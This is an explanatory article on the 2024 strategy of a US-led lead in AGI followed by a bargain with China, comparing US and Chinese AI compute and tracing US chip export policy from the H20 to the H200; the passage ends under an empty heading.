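# The democratic-lead strategy for AGI: what was expected in 2024 and what happened

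## The argument of 2024 for securing a lead and then bargaining

The democratic-lead strategy is a plan for the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and its allies would first gain a lead over China in the most advanced systems, use that lead to make the technology safe without a rival close behind, and then offer China a deal from a position of strength. The plan took shape in 2024, in four texts by people who ran AI companies or had worked for one.

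Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far surpasses them. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date. Compute is the computing power that developers need to train and run models. It comes mainly from specialised chips, above all those of the American company Nvidia.

A trained model is in practice a very large file of numbers called weights. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes them as the parameters that "encode a system's core intelligence". Anyone who copies the file has the model. Some developers publish the file, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter the model, which is called open-weight.

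Export controls are US rules that require a licence to send certain chips, or the machines that make them, to named countries or companies. The Carnegie Endowment notes that by May 2025 such rules already kept the most powerful American AI chips from a group of countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia.

### The four texts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays, in June 2024. Its chapter on China, "The Free World Must Prevail", contains the fullest version of the argument.

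*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), published on 10 July, proposed an international agreement on frontier AI centred on the United States and its allies. Cullen O'Keefe had spent four and a half years in legal and policy roles at OpenAI before becoming research director at the Institute for Law & AI.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed on 25 July with an article in the Washington Post, "Who will control the future of AI?". Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) quotes it at length and includes an interview. Ma (2024) reported on it for Fortune in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat*.

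The last of the four, Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, appeared in October. Amodei runs Anthropic and was once vice president of research at its rival OpenAI. The essay is mostly about what AI could do for medicine, mental health and poverty, but a few paragraphs on international conflict set out what he called an "entente strategy". He offered the strategy as "my current guess" and, in a note, credited it to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research organisation.

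All four men had worked at OpenAI or still did, and two of them ran companies with a commercial interest in more data centres and weaker Chinese competitors. These ties are a reason to check the argument against events rather than take it on authority, though they don't make it wrong. The idea also had support outside the industry. In December, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, called on the United States to work with allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. But the physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called the strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to America's own security interests.

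Put together, the texts yield a chain of five premises:

1. Compute gives a lead. The side with the most computing power trains the best models.
2. Denial and allies preserve the lead. The United States and its partners keep chips, chip-making machines and secrets away from the rival.
3. The lead buys time for safety. The leader can slow down at a dangerous moment without losing first place.
4. The rival sees that it cannot win.
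5. The rival accepts limits on its own AI in return for a share of the benefits.

The lead has to come first because both the safety work and the bargain depend on it. A coalition with a lead could still use it well for safety if it failed to get a bargain. Aschenbrenner comes closest to making the whole argument. The other writers cover parts of it and disagree about what some of those parts involve.

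### Building the lead and keeping it

Altman emphasised construction most. "Infrastructure is destiny when it comes to AI", he wrote, as quoted by Axios. He cited broadband as a precedent, arguing that the early laying of fibre-optic cable had kept the United States at the centre of the digital economy for decades. He wanted far more data centres and power plants, and he told Axios that state governments had to do more about power, water and manufacturing. He also asked for better security against the theft of model weights and training data, and for clear rules on exports, foreign investment and the kinds of chips and data that countries could host in their own data centres. Ma reported that Altman considered the American lead "far from guaranteed". Altman saw "no third option" between AI shaped by the United States and its allies and AI shaped by authoritarian governments.

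O'Keefe explained why the United States needs allies to deny others advanced AI chips. American firms dominate cloud computing and chip design, but the supply chain runs through several countries. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Japan, South Korea, Germany and Britain supply other equipment, materials and know-how. By O'Keefe's figure, the United States and these partners account for more than 90 per cent of the chain's value, and they can shut others out if they act together. He compared the chips to highly enriched uranium, the material at the centre of nuclear regulation. The rest of his agreement depends on the power to withhold the chips.

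Amodei described the same idea. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and semiconductor equipment. The resulting advantage might be "just a temporary one", but he thought that would be enough.

Aschenbrenner was much less sure that chips would decide the matter. He called the export controls "incredibly prescient" but spent much of the chapter explaining why China could compete anyway. China had shown that it could make chips on a 7-nanometre process, the same generation used for Nvidia's A100, and he thought that was good enough. He estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B chip delivered a third to a half of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's equivalent.

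By Aschenbrenner's arithmetic, manufacturing, including memory and packaging, makes up less than 20 per cent of the price of an Nvidia chip, because Nvidia's profit margin is so large. He put chips at 50 to 60 per cent of the cost of a data centre. Manufacturing is therefore at most about 12 per cent of the total, so tripling its cost would add roughly a quarter to the bill. A determined state could pay that. The calculation leaves out volume, and Aschenbrenner conceded that how many 7-nanometre chips China could produce was "a critical open question".

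He expected electricity to be a tighter limit than chips. The trillion-dollar cluster he foresaw would need about 100 gigawatts, and in ten years China had added generating capacity about equal to the United States' total.

Aschenbrenner thought America's real advantage lay in algorithms, the methods that let a developer get more from the same hardware. He thought that within a few years this advantage could grow to the equivalent of a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. He also thought the United States was about to give it away, because security at American AI companies was so poor that China could easily get into them. He argued that Chinese engineers could apply stolen methods, which some readers doubt, because they already had the practical skill for large training runs and a thief could pass on the missing recipe "in a one-hour call". He thought theft of the weights would be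 even worse, because a less cautious rival with a stolen copy of an automated AI researcher could overtake the country that built it.

O'Keefe and Amodei want to deny China hardware, whereas Aschenbrenner wants to deny it secrets first and hardware second. This disagreement matters for any test of the strategy because, on Aschenbrenner's account, the export controls could work as intended and the lead could still disappear.

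### What the lead is for

Aschenbrenner wanted the lead for military reasons as well as for safety. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and he used the Gulf War of 1991 to show the effect of a 20- to 30-year gap in technology. By his figures, the American-led coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have a comparable effect, and might even let the leader destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they could respond, by locating submarines and mobile launchers and building missile defences in huge numbers.

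The safety argument depends on the length of the lead. Aschenbrenner expected an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. In the middle of it, developers might need to stop for six months, or move much of their compute from developing new capabilities to research on controlling the systems. A country with what he called a healthy lead, such as two years, could use up some of it this way and remain in front, but a country only two months ahead could not.

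Aschenbrenner, reasoning from nuclear arms control, considered a treaty with China to slow down together "fanciful" while the race was close. When the United States and the Soviet Union each held thousands of warheads, cuts were stable because a side that cheated by building a few hundred more gained little. At very low levels, the same cheating would give it a decisive advantage. If a few months' lead in AGI is decisive, a secret crash programme of a few months is enough to break any agreement, and each side will fear that the other has started one.

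The same assumption causes trouble for Aschenbrenner's own plan. If a small lead gives total dominance, the country that is behind has a strong reason to attack before the gap opens. He warned that the incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous" and that states would want to disable each other's superintelligence clusters. A later proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), used this danger as the basis for deterrence.

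In his entente passage, Amodei argued that democracies need the upper hand so that they can set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, avoid defeat by authoritarian states and prevent human rights abuses inside those states. He did not base this argument on gaining time for safety. He used "powerful AI", his preferred term, to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to run in millions of copies. He summed it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He wanted "robust military superiority", which he called the stick, but gave no figure for the length of the lead.

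In O'Keefe's proposal, safety would come from regulation. Each member state would hold its frontier developers to common standards, including tests for dangerous capabilities before release, and would identify those developers by monitoring the largest users of cloud computing. The members' lead would give them leverage to spread the rules to others, and no single project would have to use up its lead by pausing.

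The authors also differed on who would build AGI. Aschenbrenner forecast in his next chapter that the US government would take over its development. Amodei wrote of close cooperation between private companies and democratic governments, while O'Keefe thought his agreement would work best if private firms did most of the frontier work. He worried that governments would be lenient with their national champions, and even more lenient with their own projects.

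### The offer to China

Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should offer China a deal "if and when it becomes clear" that America will decisively win. China would get a guarantee of non-interference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, it would join a regime of non-proliferation and safety norms backed by American military power. He argued that an earlier offer would fail because China would still hope to win, and that making no offer would be dangerous because it could provoke a last-minute attack.

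Amodei proposed that the coalition share the benefits of its AI with more and more countries in return for their help in promoting democracy, an offer he called the carrot. As the group grew, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off taking the same bargain. They would stop competing with the democracies, and in return they would receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Cold War ended in the democracies' favour.

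These offers differ in a way that affects whether a Chinese government would ever accept one. Aschenbrenner promised to leave China's political system alone, while Amodei hoped that democracies would use their lead to supply information and AI services that autocracies could not block, and that dissidents everywhere would benefit. A ruling party that accepted Amodei's bargain would gain medicine and growth, but it would face a coalition that openly hoped to weaken its control over its own population.

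O'Keefe's membership rule was looser, admitting most states willing to keep the commitments, and he left open whether members had to be democracies. He gave a practical reason to include China. If China built an independent chip industry and stayed outside the agreement, an agreement that depended on withholding chips would be "seriously weakened". He also described benefit-sharing in the most detail. Members might receive subsidised access to models, reserved computing capacity, help with local adaptation, or cash. A state could take chips or weights as its share and then leave the agreement, so the benefits have to be valuable but hard to keep after leaving.

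Altman's four points do not include offering a rival benefits in return for restraint. In his fourth point, on institutions, he suggested something like the International Atomic Energy Agency or ICANN, which coordinates internet names and addresses, Axios reported.

Aschenbrenner, Amodei and O'Keefe all drew on the nuclear precedent, in which the United States offered help with civilian nuclear power and other states accepted controls on weapons. President Eisenhower launched that policy, called "Atoms for Peace", in 1953. Of the three, only O'Keefe listed its weaknesses as a model. AI chips have far more harmless uses than enriched uranium, nuclear inspection took decades to develop, and nobody yet knew how to verify an AI agreement at an acceptable cost.

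The strategy also depends on China recognizing that it cannot win, but its proponents do not explain how China would find this out. Aschenbrenner wanted American companies to protect their research from the best intelligence services in the world, and success would also hide the evidence that is supposed to persuade China to negotiate.

### What the texts lead one to expect

The table restates the argument as expectations that events can confirm or contradict. Altman and O'Keefe mostly gave advice rather than forecasts, so the test for the rows based on their work is whether governments followed the advice and whether it worked.

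| Expectation | Source | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| AI at or above the level of skilled humans arrives | Situational Awareness; Amodei | About 2027 (Aschenbrenner); as early as 2026, possibly much later (Amodei) |
| Without far tighter security, American companies leak key AGI breakthroughs to China | Situational Awareness | Within 12 to 24 months, that is, by June 2026 |
| China can make 7-nanometre AI chips on a large scale | Situational Awareness | "In a few years", as a reasonable chance |
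| The Chinese government mounts an all-out AGI effort | Situational Awareness | None; once it grasps the stakes |
| The United States builds far more data centres and power plants and leads a coalition with clear export rules | Axios (Altman) | None |
| Allies jointly withhold chips and equipment, and this gives democracies a clear advantage | O'Keefe; Amodei | None; the advantage may be temporary |
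| The lead reaches about two years, and the leader spends part of it on safety | Situational Awareness | None; around the arrival of superintelligence |
| China concludes that it cannot win and accepts limits in return for benefits | Situational Awareness; Amodei | None; after the lead becomes clear |

Aschenbrenner and Amodei said when capable AI might arrive, and Aschenbrenner said when secrets might leak, but nobody said when China would change its mind. If China doesn't, a defender of the strategy can therefore always reply that the lead was not yet long enough or clear enough. The earlier steps are fairer tests: whether the lead grew, whether denial held, and whether anyone used the time for safety.

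### Anthropic's restatement of May 2026

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still saw no alternative to arming democracies with AI, but he now added that they should do so "carefully and within limits", because a government could turn the same tools on its own citizens. He ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the gravest risk of AI-enabled tyranny and democracies with strong AI as the next. He was also less optimistic about bargaining than in the entente passage, describing himself as a sceptic about most kinds of international cooperation on AI, with a possible exception for biological weapons.

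On 14 May 2026 his company, Anthropic, published *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, which argues that if the United States and its allies act immediately, "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" in frontier capabilities. The upper end of that range matches Aschenbrenner's two years.

The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened its controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China doesn't get the abilities that American companies release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States has failed to act or has loosened its controls. Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China makes up for the gap by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces and by selling cheap systems abroad.

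Anthropic keeps much of the 2024 argument. It still treats compute as the most important ingredient, and it argues that an advantage in compute should grow, because more compute lets a company run more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and stronger models then help to build their successors. Searching for workarounds also takes compute, Anthropic says in reply to those who think scarcity will push Chinese developers to find clever ones. Allies still matter because they make much of the chipmaking equipment. Anthropic emphasizes the link to safety more than Amodei's entente passage did. It argues that if the race is close, companies will release models without proper precautions and governments will hesitate to regulate.

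In 2024 Aschenbrenner feared that the lead would be lost to spies. Anthropic now points instead to smuggled chips, to Chinese companies that rent American chips in data centres abroad, and to distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It says that Chinese developers distil on a large scale through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It therefore calls for closing the gaps in the chip rules and funding their enforcement, making clear in law that such distillation is illegal, and promoting exports of American AI. Anthropic sells AI models, so it would benefit directly from the distillation law and the export promotion.

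The contest has also become wider and longer. Anthropic lists four fronts: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution around the world, and political stability during the economic change. It avoids calling the whole contest a "race" because it sees no finish line after which one side has won. That correction is sensible, but the bargain Aschenbrenner proposed in 2024 depended on making the offer when both sides knew the result, and that moment may never come in a contest without a finish line.

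The offer to China is also weaker, since Anthropic's paper names nothing that China would receive in exchange for restraint. Anthropic does expect a large lead to give the United States "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade, and it supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety in the meantime, "when possible". But the benefits that Amodei had wanted to offer as a carrot now reach other countries as American exports, and in the favourable scenario Chinese companies sell only to "a narrow group of autocracies". The military threat is also milder, an AI advantage that deters aggression rather than one that could disarm an opponent.

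Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American models led by "at least several months", and warned that such figures are uncertain. That is much closer to its bad scenario for 2028 than to its good one. The company attributes the narrow lead to the loopholes, so its forecast can be tested only if governments close them. If they do and Chinese models still follow within months, the problem is the premise that compute gives a lasting lead. The forecast cannot be settled before 2028.

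## How much AI computing power each side has, and why it matters

AI companies use compute in three ways. First, they run experiments to find out which changes to a model's design will help, because nobody can tell in advance. Then they do the final training, in which many thousands of chips work together to set the model's weights. After that, they run the finished model for its users, which engineers call inference.

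Demand for computing power is growing fast. Chris McGuire wrote in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) that the compute used for a frontier training run had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. McGuire is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and argues for strict export controls. According to figures in *AI chips*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run agents, AI systems that work through long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while total compute grew 2.6-fold.

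Training models, running experiments and serving customers compete for the same chips. A company with few chips may still train one good model, but it will have fewer left for experiments and customers. AI agents now do some of the research at AI companies, so a shortage of chips for inference can also slow the search for better methods.

### A common scale for chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the US export controls, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP):

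TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

An operation is one addition or multiplication, and the bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026). Multiplying the trillions of operations a second by the bit length gives 989 × 16 = 15,824. On 8-bit numbers the chip performs 1,979 trillion operations a second, and the same calculation gives 15,832. The two results nearly match because the chip works about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long.

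The table combines rates from Epoch AI and McGuire with Nvidia's published specifications. It includes memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves on and off the chip, because TPP doesn't measure it.

| Chip | TPP | Relative to H100 | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 8,000 | 0.5 | 1.6 or 4.0, by version |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,700 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
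| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 1 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,832 | 1 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 2.3 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000, on 4-bit numbers | 3.4 | 8.0 |

Nvidia designed the H800 and H20 for China to comply with the export rules at the time. The H800 calculates as fast as an H100 but has slower links to other chips. The H20 calculates far more slowly than an H100 but has more memory bandwidth, so it is much better at running models than its total processing performance (TPP) suggests. According to the trade site Forkast, a January 2026 rule allows licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000, which includes the H200 but not Blackwell chips.

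Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a newer chip with a lower TPP than its older one. When the company announced a product based on the Ascend 950 with almost three times the H20's performance, Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* suggested that it might come close to the H100. However, three times the H20's TPP is less than half the H100's.

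The real gap is probably wider than the one on paper. McGuire cites researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who found that the 910C performs about 60 per cent as well as an H100. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI writes that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia.

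Huawei has responded by connecting more chips in each system. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack, and a successor due in late 2026 connects 8,192. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best in this area, though distant chips in the larger system have to share congested links. Huawei also has to make enough chips to fill these systems. Even on assumptions generous to Huawei, McGuire expects fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of the larger ones by 2027, compared with almost 300,000 comparable Nvidia racks.

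### Each country's share

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute run from about 5 to 15 per cent, mainly because they count different things.

The highest figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, which put about three-quarters of the performance of known AI clusters in the United States in May 2025 and 15 per cent in China. These shares are based on where the machines are located. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that location doesn't settle who uses a machine, because customers can rent many of these systems over a network. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese data as a lower bound because so little information about China's computing infrastructure is public.

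Counting by owner gives a much smaller Chinese share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent, and Google had about a quarter. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's.

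The 5 per cent leaves out smuggled chips and the foreign computers that Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* put worldwide sales at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so 5 per cent is about a million. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would raise China's share to 8 to 10 per cent. Epoch AI's more recent *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including China's own chips.

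The United States has between five and fourteen times as much compute as China, depending on the method used to estimate it. Counting only chips gives a smaller lead of about three to one. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, projected 14.3 million American accelerators (AI chips) and 4.6 million Chinese ones by the end of 2025, but CSIS points out that the gap in computing power is larger.

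In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic forecast that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have access to "roughly 11 times more compute" than China's AI sector. Anthropic attributes this figure to "one study" but doesn't name the study in its text or state the assumptions. The figure could refer to all the chips in use or to one year's production, which are very different quantities.

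The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, legally or otherwise. The range depends on whether one rates Blackwell chips by their speed with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. Unrestricted sales of the H200 to China would cut the advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. An elevenfold lead would therefore be low for one year's new compute under strict controls. It is close to the ratio of compute the two countries already have, so forecasting it means expecting a steady lead more than a growing one.

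### What China can make

Anthropic also wrote that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much total processing performance (TPP) as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. These figures match the ones in McGuire's study that assume a deliberately high estimate of Huawei's production. McGuire multiplied the number of chips each company would make by the TPP of each model, using the product plans that both companies published in 2025.

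| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's compute relative to Nvidia's, aggressive case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the median case, Huawei's output starts at under 3 per cent of Nvidia's and falls to 1 per cent by 2027. The percentage falls even though Huawei's chip count doubles each year, because McGuire assumes that Nvidia releases a much stronger chip every year and makes more chips. He leaves out other manufacturers. Including them would probably widen the American lead. He calculates that Google's own chips added about a third to Nvidia's total in 2025, while those of Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei, would add about an eighth to Huawei's.

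McGuire's aggressive case was closer to the truth than he expected. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei alone made 800,000, the number McGuire chose as an extreme. For 2026 Epoch AI expects 1.5 million, halfway between his two cases.

Even so, Epoch AI arrives at almost the same share. It converts Huawei's 1.5 million chips into 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 5.9 million into 23 million, which puts Huawei at just under 4 per cent, or 6 per cent at the top of the range. The two studies rely on some of the same company plans, but Epoch AI estimated its chip count from memory supplies instead of assuming a number, so the result doesn't depend on one analyst's guess about Huawei's factories.

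Three limits hold Chinese production down, and American and allied export controls are behind much of each.

China cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, has to use older ones and print each layer in several passes. This is slow and raises the cost. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

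**Yield** is the share of chips that come out working. Defects fall at random across a silicon wafer, so a larger piece is more likely to contain one. In Epoch AI's example, if 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, the same rate of defects would leave only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre pieces usable. Large AI chips are therefore hard to make on an immature process. Huawei's 910C contains two pieces of about 665 square millimetres. The newer 950 contains two of about 400, probably because Huawei accepted a weaker chip to get more working ones.

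AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks in late 2024, just before US controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. China's main producer, CXMT, is expanding quickly but from a very low base.

Memory is the tightest of the three for now. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC's capacity would soon stop limiting Huawei. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, of which only about 240,000 would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 would use slower memory that China can make itself, and most of the rest would rely on stockpiled or smuggled supplies.

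If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would produce about 0.5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of it. By 2028, Nvidia's memory advantage could shrink to 11 times as CXMT expands, but its advantage per gigabyte would grow to about nine times as its chips improve. Huawei would then produce about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

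Some analysts are more optimistic about China. According to Forkast, Bernstein Research expects Chinese suppliers to fill 55 per cent of the domestic market in 2027, up from 17 per cent in 2023, and to produce more than the country needs by 2028. The consultancy Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts China only one generation behind in HBM. Nvidia told The Wire China that China's ability to produce competitive AI systems at scale "is a fact", but it had an interest in saying so, because Chinese self-sufficiency is its best argument for being allowed to sell there.

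These forecasts conflict less with McGuire's than they first appear to, because Huawei can take most of a market that Nvidia has left and still make very few chips by world standards. But Bernstein's prediction of a surplus by 2028 does contradict McGuire, who expects China's shortage to get worse because demand for compute is growing faster than Chinese factories can increase production.

### Aschenbrenner's two predictions

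In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wrote that "7nm is enough!" and that electricity, more than chips, would limit the largest clusters.

Aschenbrenner was broadly right about the quality and price of Chinese chips. SMIC's 7-nanometre process produces usable AI processors. The newsletter Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses the Chinese company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. In Epoch AI's comparison, which assumes a price for Huawei's Ascend 950, that chip costs about 3.4 times as much as Nvidia's B300 for the same performance. This is slightly worse than Aschenbrenner's estimate of two to three times, but the two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

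China's problem was making enough chips, a question Aschenbrenner had left open. Being willing to pay more for each chip doesn't make up for a shortage of factories and memory. He noted in a footnote that Chinese chips still used foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and wondered why the United States had not restricted it, which it did six months later. He also compared Chinese chips with the ones Nvidia was selling in 2024, and Nvidia has since released more powerful ones. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and McGuire expects it to be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027.

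His prediction about electricity has so far been wrong for China. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia runs about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, not counting cooling. At that rate, all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts. Aschenbrenner cited growth in Chinese generating capacity that works out at more than 100 gigawatts a year. China has far more electricity than its AI chips can use. The Horinger centre has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one.

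Electricity may matter more for the United States, where chips are plentiful but permits are slow. In *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor argues that China could overtake the United States in compute after 2030 if it masters extreme ultraviolet lithography while American developers run short of power. Nobody has built a 100-gigawatt cluster of the kind Aschenbrenner was writing about.

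### Does the larger share win?

Those who emphasize compute share argue that its benefits accumulate. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) quotes Lennart Heim of RAND, who wrote in May 2025 that a "compute advantage compounds into a broader economic advantage over time". In the title of his article, Heim conceded that Chinese models were catching up but said America's real advantage lay elsewhere. On this view, a good Chinese model shows what one company could do with its chips, while the country's total computing power determines how many people and businesses can use such models and how many experiments go into the next one. Anthropic takes the same position.

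Statements by Chinese developers support part of this. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper.

Chinese companies have perhaps a tenth of the world's compute, yet in May 2026 Anthropic itself described their models as "not far behind", with an American lead of at least several months. If compute determined model quality as directly as the argument implies, the gap should be much larger. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that Chinese developers have concentrated on getting more from limited hardware. It also describes a Chinese government more interested in efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world than in AGI. A country with those aims may not need to match American compute.

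A country's share of AI computing power is a poor guide to what any one of its companies can do. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. China had 1 to 2 million, including smuggled chips. A single developer with all of China's chips could have matched a typical American one. China's chips are spread across many companies, but the comparison shows how a country with far less total computing power can still produce a model close to the best.

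Anthropic says Chinese models stay close because of distillation and loopholes in the chip rules. That may be right, but the same evidence fits the view that followers need much less compute than leaders. As long as Chinese labs can use distillation and those loopholes, a narrow gap between models can't show which explanation is correct.

The forecasts for 2027 are a better test of how much compute share matters. McGuire and Epoch AI both expect Huawei's best chip to fall about seventeen times behind Nvidia's. McGuire expects Huawei's total output to drop to 1 or 2 per cent of Nvidia's, and Epoch AI expects about 1 per cent if Huawei has only Chinese HBM. If compute share matters as much as Heim and Anthropic believe, Chinese models should start to fall further behind, unless large licensed sales of American chips make up for the shortage. Those who think compute share is only weakly linked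 to model performance have published no comparable figure, but if they are right, Chinese models should stay within months of the best American ones even as the hardware gap widens.

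## Chip sales to China from the H20 to the H200

How far China falls behind in computing power depends partly on which chips the US government lets Nvidia sell there. Washington changed its policy several times between April 2025 and December 2026. When it allowed sales of powerful chips, the Chinese government kept most of them out.

### Two rules and the chips built to fit them

The first controls on AI chips, issued on 7 October 2022, covered chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and an interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The H100 exceeded both limits. Nvidia cut its interconnect bandwidth from 900 gigabytes a second to 400, left its computing speed unchanged, and could sell the resulting chip, the H800, in China without a licence.

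BIS ended that with a second rule on 17 October 2023. It dropped the limit on links, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a licence. To catch weaker chips that buyers might combine in large numbers, it also introduced a measure called performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Restrictions began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of modest density, and at 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368 and an area of 814 square millimetres. Its TPP was below the 2,400 limit, and its density of 2.9 was too low for the 1,600 limit to apply. Neither rule covered memory bandwidth, which was the H20's main strength.

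### The H20 in 2025

The Trump administration closed this gap in April 2025. Nvidia told investors on 15 April that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any chip with the same memory bandwidth, and that it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and orders. The government said it was worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

The government relented three months later. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in Washington and then officials in Beijing, and the company said it would resume sales, according to a Reuters report in cash.ch's *Nvidia nimmt Verkauf von Grafikprozessorchips nach Peking wieder auf*. In August Trump said that Nvidia and its American rival AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales in return for licences, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip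 exports to China* (2025). PC Gamer's *Trump says Nvidia's 'super-duper advanced' Blackwell AI chips* quotes him playing down the concession to reporters. He said that the H20 was "obsolete" and that China already had the equivalent, but that he might also consider a Blackwell chip with 30 to 50 per cent of its performance removed.

By then Beijing had begun to discourage purchases, first with guidance against the H20. In September it ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to cancel purchases of the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia designed for China, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*, which cites the Financial Times. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, pushed the policy to reduce reliance on American technology.

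The revenue-sharing deal therefore produced little trade. The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025) quotes Senator Mike Rounds, who said of Nvidia after meeting Huang in December 2025, "They currently do not sell chips in China." Huang's explanation was that Chinese buyers would no longer accept degraded chips, so he argued that the United States should offer better ones.

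### The terms of the H200 approval

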